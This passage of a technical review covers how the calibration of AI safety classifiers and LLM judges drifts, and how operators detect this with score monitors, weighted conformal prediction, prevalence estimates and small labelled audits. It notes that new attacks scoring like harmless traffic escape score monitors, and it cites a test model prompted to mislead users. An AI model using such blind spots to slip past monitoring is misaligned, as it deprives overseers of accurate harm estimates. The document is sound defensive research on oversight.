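| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Mixed-language prompts | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Long contexts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreaks | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Optimised suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Leong reports detection in 86.8% of runs, with a mean delay of 39.7 items at a window of 100. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

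The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so an alarm shows that the mix of scores changed, not that the classifier became less accurate or its calibration worse. A classifier that perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts would show the largest change in scores and raise the alarm quickly, while one that scored every harmful prompt like a harmless one would raise it only by chance.

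Harmless text triggered some of the alarms. The test code cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long-context examples. The monitor still raised an alarm after 25 to 47 items on average. An estimated 14% to 30% of the paraphrased and mixed-language examples were refusals from the model asked to do the rewriting.

The streams switched completely from one collection to the other, which made detection easier. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS monitor detected 80% of shifts only when new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate small deviations, detected shifts in which new prompts made up 4% of traffic, after about 930 items. Even 4% is far above the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's production system refused on live traffic.

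Mixed harmless traffic caused many more false alarms. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the mixed traffic. Leong had excluded prompts that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so real traffic might cause more false alarms. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why.

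When both tests used the same 500 reference scores, the betting test was slower to detect a shift than the KS monitor, needing 35.7 items on average compared with 27.5. The preprint has a single author, Leong, and its revised version makes 19 corrections, but recalculating all 800 runs changed the detection rate only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

### Conformal prediction and its weighted form

An operator who has detected a shift may want to keep using old labels. Conformal prediction converts each score into a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%:

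1. For each labelled calibration item, calculate an error equal to one minus the probability that the scorer gave the true label. A harmful item with a probability of harm of 0.8 has an error of 0.2.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these errors do not exceed.
3. For a new item, include every label that would have an error of at most q.

With q = 0.3, an item that scores 0.8 gets only the label "harmful", because the error is 0.2 if the item is harmful and 0.8 if it is not. An item that scores 0.5 gets no label with q = 0.3 and both labels with q = 0.6. When an item gets no label or both, the operator can withhold a verdict and ask a person.

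If new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. This percentage is called coverage. Even with good coverage, the calibration map f can be wrong at some scores.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to covariate shift by giving each calibration item an importance weight and using the weighted errors to find q.

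Suppose short prompts always have errors below 0.2, and errors on long prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 80% of the source prompts are short, q is about 0.5. If only 20% of the target prompts are short, weighting raises q to 0.875. The operator then gets a single label only for scores below 0.125 or above 0.875.

Large weights reduce precision here too. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the maximum weight is 21, and guarantees based on that maximum effectively divide the calibration set's size by 21.

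### Why the estimated weights collapsed

Operators don't know the true weights, so they usually estimate them by training a second classifier to distinguish source items from target items. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an item a 75% chance of coming from the target, that item is about three times as common in the target as in the source, so its weight is 3.

If this classifier separates source and target items perfectly, it gives every source item almost no chance of coming from the target, so all the weights fall towards zero. Leong set a minimum weight of 0.1, and for three of the four safety classifiers every calibration weight ended up at that minimum. Because the weights were all equal, the correction did almost nothing.

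The effective sample size, the usual warning sign, was also misleading. It was about 300 out of 300, which normally means that weighting has reduced precision very little, but here it was that high because the weights contained no information about the target.

A linear classifier with more coordinates than training items can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the items were assigned to the groups at random. The safety classifiers represent each text with 768 to 4,096 numbers, and Leong had only a few hundred texts.

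Leong tested this explanation by randomly dividing harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200. Using Text-Moderation's 768 coordinates, the second classifier identified the group correctly for 94% of its training items, but its AUROC on other items was 0.53, close to chance. The weights partly collapsed, with 30% at the minimum. DeBERTa also has 768 coordinates, but its weights did not collapse in this test, so the number of coordinates can't be the only cause.

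The table shows coverage on two of the shifts, calculated from the gaps that Leong reports. The intended coverage was 90%.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks, unweighted | Jailbreaks, weighted | Paraphrases, unweighted | Paraphrases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
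| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Leong then reduced the representations to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of coordinates that vary most. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose by 33 percentage points to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128.

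Leong calls the jailbreak condition "temporal shift", but did not order the prompts by date. Leong also did not retest the coverage gains at 32 dimensions on paraphrases or optimised suffixes, or measure how many sets contained both labels. The number of sets with both labels matters because a scorer that always returned both would have 100% coverage and be useless.

More fundamentally, these gains don't show a successful correction for covariate shift. Every calibration item was harmless, while Leong labelled every item after the shift as harmful. If the text determines the label, no text could belong to both groups. This violates the overlap requirement, which *KMM-CP* (2026) also states for weighted conformal prediction, so no correct weights existed. Coverage probably rose because a higher q allowed the label "harmful" at lower scores, which also produced more sets with both labels.

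*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes another weighted version for prevalence shift. It wouldn't help here either, because it needs harmful items in the calibration sample.

### Estimating how much harm there is

If only the prevalence of harm has changed, an evaluator can estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled scores. Expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this purpose, alternates between two steps:

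1. Use the current estimate of prevalence to correct each item's probability of harm with Bayes' rule.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose a scorer flags 90% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones, and half of the source items were harmful. The old calibration gives flagged items an 82% chance of being harmful and the others 11%. In the target, the scorer flags 27% of items. Averaging these probabilities over the target items gives a harm rate of 30%. The following rounds give 22%, 17% and 15%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%.

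The method assumes that only prevalence has changed and that the predicted probabilities are accurate on the source data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that convergence to the true prevalence requires complete calibration rather than a weaker form. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that after temperature scaling, average predictions still differed systematically from the true class proportions, even without a shift.

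Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction when the verdict is yes or no. It also gives 10% in the example and does not need calibrated probabilities. But it too assumes that only the prevalence changed, so agreement between the methods is not evidence for that assumption.

In this example, the answer would be 30%, the first estimate, if f had stayed the same, but 10% if the score distributions within each group had stayed the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that assuming a stable f makes estimated changes in prevalence smaller, while assuming stable score distributions within groups makes them larger and can push estimates to 0% or 100%. The choice of assumption matters less when the scorer is more accurate.

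### Trials on safety scorers

Wu and Resnick applied both assumptions to Jigsaw's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer. They asked crowdworkers to label comments on news topics from August 2021, fitted a calibration, and used it to estimate toxicity in each week of 2022. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The methods gave a range of estimates for each platform and week. A wider range means the estimate depends more on the assumption, but only fresh labels could show which assumption was right.

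*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) states that nobody had yet discussed using these methods to monitor online content. That overlooks Wu and Resnick's study, but such trials are clearly scarce. The 2025 paper also notes that most tests of prevalence estimation cover prevalence shift, and few cover covariate or concept shift.

The methods work when their assumption holds. In Landesberg and Narayan's simulations of prevalence shifts, the Rogan–Gladen correction had an average error below 0.007, while estimates from a reused calibration map were off by up to 0.14. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction can bias comparisons between models if evaluators use the same error rates for every model when the judge's actual error rates differ between them.

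The correction can also fail when a judge misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge in a live service for customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns that people had identified, and flagged nothing in one batch. The formula cannot recover the true rate from zero flags, and the paper concludes that zero flags set no upper limit on that rate without human labels.

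Prevalence on a platform can also depend on how many people see each item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates must then be weighted by views. If a labelling model makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, error rates from an ordinary validation sample will give the wrong correction.

### Failures that leave the scores unchanged

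A score monitor can detect a calibration failure only if the failure changes the scores of enough items.

| Change | Does the score distribution change? | What stops being accurate |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful items of familiar kinds | Yes | f |
| Harmless items of a new kind that score high | Yes | f and the false-positive rate |
| A new attack that scores like harmless traffic | No | f and the false-negative rate |
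| Harmful answers in neutral language, with the same overall mix of scores | No | f and the error rates |
| A wider harm policy | No | f, and usually the error rates |

Prevalence estimation also misses a change in the harm rate if the score distribution stays the same. Both methods combine target scores with quantities fixed in the source, so in that case they return the old harm rate.

Monitoring the representations of the text can reveal some of these changes. In a further test, Leong compared representations instead of scores and detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window. This method might reveal a new attack even if its scores look ordinary, but it would not reveal a change in harm policy.

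More sensitive monitors will also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore advises against raising an alarm for every shift. Its sequential test checks whether a model's error rate has risen, and it works even if the target data keep changing. The test needs true labels for at least some target items, but they can arrive late.

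## Small labelled audits, recalibration and how often to repeat it

To check whether f still holds in a target, operators have to label some of the target's items. How many they need to label depends on how large an error they can accept and how rare harm is.

### The residual test

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test of the mean condition, which requires the errors in f to average zero across the target:

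1. Fit f on labelled source items.
2. Draw a random audit sample from the target and label it.
3. For each audited item, calculate the residual Y − f(S), where Y is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero.
5. If it does not, reuse f. If it does, refit f with target labels or decline to report a harm rate for that target.

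Suppose f predicts that 12% of 200 audited responses are harmful, and the readers find that 18% are. The average residual is 0.06. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3 / √200 = 0.021, so the average is nearly three standard errors from zero and f fails.

The evaluator also has to allow for error in f itself, because f is usually fitted to a small sample. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, 95% confidence intervals that treated the fitted f as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting f on many resampled versions of the labelled data and correcting each estimate by the average residual raised this to about 95%.

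### The trial on Arena prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The outcome was response quality on a scale from 0 to 1, not harm. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, supplied the scores, and GPT-5 the trusted labels. They fitted f on responses from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other set-ups.

| Target | What changed | Result |
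|---|---|---|
| Clone | Only the random seed | Passed |
| Premium | A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Prompt-engineered | The system prompt | Passed |
| Unhelpful | A system prompt telling the model to confuse and mislead users | Failed, average residual −0.31 |

The negative residual means that f overrated the unhelpful responses by 0.31 on average. They ranked last before and after correction, so only f's estimate of their quality was unusable.

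The passes are encouraging because one of them involved a change of model. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same developer and received the same grading prompt, so the test would not reveal a bias they share. The failure was also easy to detect, because with a standard deviation of 0.3, an error of 0.31 is more than seven standard errors from zero in an audit of only 50 responses. A separate experiment on programming tasks found a subtler failure, a statistically significant average residual of −0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

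The audit tests only the average error, so f can pass and still be wrong at the highest and lowest scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within each tenth of the score range, but that takes many more labels. An audit of 200 has about 20 labels in each tenth. If the standard deviation within each tenth is also 0.3, that is enough to reliably detect only average errors of about 0.19 or more.

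A failure is more informative because, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows, the absolute value of the average residual cannot exceed the average size of the calibration error. An average residual of 0.06 across the whole target therefore means that f is wrong by at least 0.06 on average.

### How many labels an audit needs

For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting an average error δ, the number of labels is

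n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If σ is 0.3, detecting an error of 0.05 takes (2.8 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 282 labels.

| Labels | Smallest average error with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 0.059 |
| 282 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each target. With 50 labels, a calibration that is off by 0.05 would pass 78% of the time, so a rule that allows reuse after any pass makes reuse easier for teams that run small audits. Afrin and Shihab caution against treating a failure to reject as approval.

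A stricter rule is to reuse f only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average residual lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A small audit then fails even if f is accurate, because its interval is too wide. If f is exactly right on average and σ is 0.3, an audit needs about 378 labels to have an 80% chance of passing.

Stronger guarantees can require far more labels. Afrin and Shihab devised a certificate that rejects a reused calibration only when its error provably exceeds a chosen tolerance. They tested it on judges that estimated whether answers to general questions were correct. Even with 1,024 labels, it had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure, partly because its formula compares the source and the target through several separately estimated averages and subtracts a safety margin for each. With one calibration and 1,024 labels on each side, the margins add up to about 0.30, so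 smaller errors can't trigger a rejection.

### When harm is rare

An evaluator would see a standard deviation of 0.3 if about 10% of responses were harmful and the scorer barely separated them from the harmless ones. The harmful share of live traffic is usually far lower, so a random audit may contain no harmful items.

If an audit of 300 labelled items finds no harmful ones, the true harm rate could still be nearly 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 harmless items in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If f predicted a rate of 0.1%, this audit could not rule out a true rate nine times as high.

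The t-test can also reject a correct calibration. Suppose f correctly predicts an average harm rate of 0.5%. About 22% of audits of 300 items will contain no harmful ones, and in those audits every residual is a small negative number. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average residual is almost nine standard errors below zero, and the test rejects f. Comparing the number of harmful items with the number f predicts avoids this mistake. f predicts 1.5 harmful items in this example, so finding none is not a reason to reject it.

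Distinguishing a harm rate of 2% from a predicted 1% takes roughly 1,500 random labels, and measuring the whole calibration curve takes more. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule of thumb from medicine that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At a harm rate of 1%, finding that many harmful responses means labelling 10,000 to 20,000 random responses.

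### Sampling by score

Evaluators can find more harmful responses with the same number of labels by oversampling those with high scores. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the evaluator can label 600. A simple random sample would contain about six harmful responses. The evaluator instead draws 300 responses with high scores and 300 with low scores.

| Score | Responses | Harmful | Labels | Harmful items expected among them | Weight of each label |
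|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 800 | 300 | 120 | 6.7 |
| Low | 98,000 | 200 | 300 | 0.6 | 327 |

About 20% of the labelled items are harmful, so their simple average would greatly overstate the harm rate of 1%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The estimate of the average residual becomes

(1/N) × Σ (Y − f(S)) / π,

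where N is the number of responses in the target, the sum runs over the labelled items, and π is the item's chance of selection. A high-scoring response has a chance of 300/2,000, so it stands for 6.7 responses. A low-scoring one stands for 327.

The evaluator has to sample low scores too. If all 600 labels went to high-scoring responses, the audit would miss the 200 of the 1,000 harmful responses that scored low, and adding more labels in the high group would not find them. Landesberg and Narayan therefore require that responses in every score range where evaluators will use f have some chance of being labelled.

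Harm among low-scoring responses remains hard to measure. In this example, 54% of audits would find no harm in the 300 low-scoring responses labelled, but there could still be up to about 970 harmful responses in the whole low-scoring group. Finding one harmful response in the sample would add 327 to the estimated total.

The best way to split the labels depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The even split lowers the standard error of the overall harm rate from 0.41 to 0.26 percentage points, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Labelling about 109 high-scoring and 491 low-scoring responses would minimise that standard error, at 0.22 points. But the harmful share of the high-scoring group would then be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, compared with under six for the even split. An operator who mainly wants to know how many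 flags are correct should therefore label more high-scoring responses.

### Resetting the intercept, resetting the slope or refitting the curve

When f fails an audit, the evaluator can apply Platt scaling to the old probabilities:

logit f_new(s) = a × logit f_old(s) + b.

The smallest repair is to reset only the intercept b and keep the slope a at 1, which is enough when only the prevalence has changed. Resetting the slope too corrects probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Correcting a curve that has become too high in the middle and too low at both ends requires refitting the whole curve, for example with isotonic regression.

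Landesberg and Narayan mention an even simpler repair, adding the average residual to the estimated average. This corrects the average for that target but leaves f wrong at individual scores, so they prefer refitting f.

Estimating the intercept takes the least data, but its precision still depends on how many harmful items the audit contains. When harm is rare, the standard error is at best about 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful items. With 10 harmful items, the corrected odds of harm could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.9. With 100, the factor is about 1.2. Estimating the slope also requires harmful and harmless items across a range of scores. Refitting the curve requires enough labels in each part of the range. Measuring the harmful share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 labels in a part where half the items are harmful, so five such parts would take about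 480.

Afrin and Shihab compared calibrations fitted on one kind of task with a single temperature fitted on only 16 labels from the target task. The 16-label temperature had a "harm rate" of 9%, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source task. Harm rate here apparently means the share of cases in which a correction made the probabilities worse.

This was easier than it sounds because the judges' raw probabilities were so inaccurate. Their average Brier score (the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome) was 0.414 on the target tasks, whereas answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. A temperature can bring every probability as close to 0.5 as necessary, so even a rough estimate of the temperature could remove much of the error. Moving probabilities toward 0.5 wouldn't work for rare harm, where the correct probabilities are mostly near zero. At a harm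 rate of 1%, 85% of random samples of 16 contain no harmful item.

A team could instead use its labels to measure the scorer's two error rates in the target and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. This works poorly if the scorer flags harmful and harmless items at similar rates, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out can happen even when overall accuracy is high. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison on human preferences between pairs of answers, the error-rate correction had a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.004 for calibrating the continuous score with the same number of labels. The error-rate correction can become the more accurate method if prevalence shifts.

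### Evidence from lung transplants

Medicine has the longest record of updating calibrations, because hospitals have used statistical models to predict patients' risks for decades. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared the same three kinds of update in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They built a model to predict the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, using American patients from 2007 to 2009, and applied it to 10,948 later patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

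They also tried a procedure that Vergouwe and colleagues had proposed for choosing the update. It tests whether a fully refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the old model, then the old model with a new intercept, and then the old model with a new intercept and slope. It chooses the first of these three that the refitted model does not significantly improve on, or the refitted model if it improves on all three. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends this procedure to outcomes with more than two categories.

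The table gives the Brier score (lower is better) and the calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| Update | Brier score, every quarter | Slope, every quarter | Brier score, every two years | Slope, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
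| Vergouwe's procedure | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.58 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.57 |

Resetting only the intercept worked about as well as anything else, probably because the main change was in the average risk, which fell from 17.8% to 13.2%. Predicting the average risk of 13.2% for every later patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115. The model did slightly worse than that without updates and slightly better once its intercept was reset.

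Refitting every quarter failed because each refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Adding the previous seven quarters of data to each refit raised the slope from 0.02 to 0.76 and lowered the Brier score to 0.113. Vergouwe's procedure is meant to prevent refitting on weak evidence, but it selected a full refit in five of the 24 quarters. Schnellinger and colleagues applied each update on top of the last, so one bad refit could have made the next test more likely to lead to another.

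A safety calibration usually has one input, the score, so refitting its curve is easier than refitting a medical model with many inputs. But most small audits contain fewer harmful items than the 60 deaths a quarter. The medical guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises measuring a model's performance on new data before updating it, and warns that a new intercept or slope may not be enough if errors vary inconsistently across the range of predictions.

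### How calibration drifted in hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues describe two long records in which a model kept ranking patients well while its probabilities became steadily less accurate.

Davis and colleagues built models to predict kidney injury in hospital patients, using 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals, and tracked the models' performance until 2012. AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. This happened with logistic regression and also with more flexible models such as random forests and neural networks.

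The other record covers 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, for which EuroSCORE predicted the risk of death. At the start it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. AUROC showed no steady decline. If surgeons had corrected the model once at the start, by multiplying every prediction by 4.1/5.6, it would have predicted 5.6% at the end, still twice the actual rate. The predicted and actual rates diverged partly because patients became older and sicker while care improved.

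A change of place can affect a model's calibration as much as the passage of time. Researchers tested a model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that in a new group, the number of deaths could plausibly be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. They conclude that no single study can validate a model permanently, and they recommend repeated validation and updating.

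Hospitals have two advantages over operators of AI systems. They usually learn which patients died without paying anyone to label the outcomes, and their patients don't try to get around the model. But a medical model can prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted death, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. An operator who blocks a response can still save it and have someone judge whether it was harmful.

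### Why a new release needs its own labels

Medical drift took years to become large, but a new AI model can change the relation between scores and outcomes in a day. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this change across successive versions of coding agents, models that fix software problems by themselves. The outcome was whether the agent's code passed the project's tests, so the study concerns success, not harm. Li used 20 pairs of versions, 250 tasks and three unchanged judges. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, changes in the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison between the two versions.

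Correcting the new version's results with the error rates measured on the old version raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

For example, suppose the old and new versions both solve half the tasks. A judge accepts 70% of the working solutions from each version, but it accepts 30% of the old version's broken solutions and 36% of the new version's. Overall, it accepts 50% of the old version's solutions and 53% of the new version's, so the uncorrected comparison is wrong by 3 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives the new version a success rate of (0.53 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 57.5%, which is wrong by 7.5 points.

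Sampling noise grows in the same way, so not all of the 19.5 points came from real changes in the judges' errors. In a quarter of Li's resampled datasets, at least one judge no longer accepted working solutions more often than broken ones, so the correction could not be calculated.

Li also found that judges accepted broken solutions more often when more capable agents produced them. If the same is true of other outcomes, the errors won't average out over successive releases, because each release is usually more capable than the last.

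Rescoring a saved set of labelled outputs shows whether the judge has changed, but it cannot reveal this problem because the set contains no outputs from the new version. Li therefore recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks, with about 40 tasks as a rough minimum. That is enough to detect only large differences. If the outcome differs between the versions on 20% of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions on 40 tasks extends about 14 percentage points either way. Adding the judge's verdicts helps little. With 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed the interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

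### Fixed schedules and triggers

An operator can repeat the audit at fixed intervals or whenever something happens that might have changed f. Each trigger calls for different labels.

| Trigger | What to label | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New response model | Its responses, paired with the old model's on the same prompts | Changes in users or attacks since the prompts were collected |
| New attack family | Responses to that family | Attacks that nobody has identified |
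| Alarm from a score monitor | Recent items, including low-scoring ones | Failures that leave the scores unchanged |
| New harm policy | Saved items, under the new policy | Other changes since the items were saved |

The main argument for triggers is speed. If a team audits every quarter and releases a new model the day after an audit, it may use a wrong calibration for three months. Triggers also focus labelling on the responses affected by a change. If a new attack accounts for 0.5% of traffic, a random audit of 300 responses will contain one or two examples of it on average, too few to estimate how often it causes harm.

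*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a system that recommends products, describes a procedure of this kind. At each major version update, experts label recent outputs and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge has become substantially worse, the team trains it further on the new labels.

The argument for a fixed schedule is that many changes happen without any event that would trigger an audit. Providers can alter a system without announcing it, users change gradually, and a successful attack may go unnoticed. A scheduled random sample can catch the resulting failures if they are common enough to appear in it. It also estimates the current harm rate without anyone having to guess what changed. A team with enough labels would use both scheduled and triggered audits.

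A change of readers can look like a change in f. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists examined 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. If different people label each audit, the average residual may change because the new readers are stricter. Including some items from earlier audits, without telling the readers which they are, would help separate the two causes.

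### Choosing an interval

More frequent audits leave fewer labels for each one. With 1,200 labels a year and a standard deviation of 0.3, a team could run monthly audits of 100 items, each with an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.084. Quarterly audits of 300 would have the same chance of detecting an error of 0.048, but the team might discover a large failure two months later than with monthly audits. The team can instead label 100 items a month and test the latest month alone and the last three months combined, as long as no release or policy change falls within those three months.

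Testing more often also causes more false alarms. If f stays correct and each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests keeps the yearly chance below 5%, but detecting an error of 0.05 then takes about 495 labels a month instead of 282.

Landesberg and Narayan give a formula for dividing a budget between cheap scores and expensive labels when estimating an average. The best ratio of labels to scores is the square root of the product of two ratios: the cost of a score to the cost of a label, and the variance each label contributes to the variance each score contributes. With the costs and variances from one of their examples, a team should label about 17% of the responses it scores. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, the figure would be about 2%. The formula minimises the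 error of a single estimate, so it doesn't determine when to repeat the audit.

The transplant study gives direct evidence on how often to update, and it suggests that even infrequent updates give most of the benefit. Resetting the intercept every two years lowered the Brier score almost as much as resetting it every quarter, though other measures of calibration favoured the shorter interval more clearly. But the risk of death in that study changed gradually over six years, so these intervals can't be applied to a service that changes its model every few months.

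No published trial appears to have compared recalibration intervals for harm scores. The closest is the experiment by Piet and colleagues on weekly and monthly retraining, which measured how many jailbreaks a detector missed, not whether its probabilities were accurate. The recommended audit sizes of 50 to 200 labels and 40 paired tasks also come from studies of response quality and coding success rather than harm.

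An operator could instead set the interval from its own audits, but small audits estimate the rate of drift only roughly. If the average residual rises from 0.01 to 0.03 in three months, and each audit has 282 labels, the standard error of the change is 0.025, which is larger than the change itself. The operator could not reliably project from this that the residual will reach 0.05 three months later.
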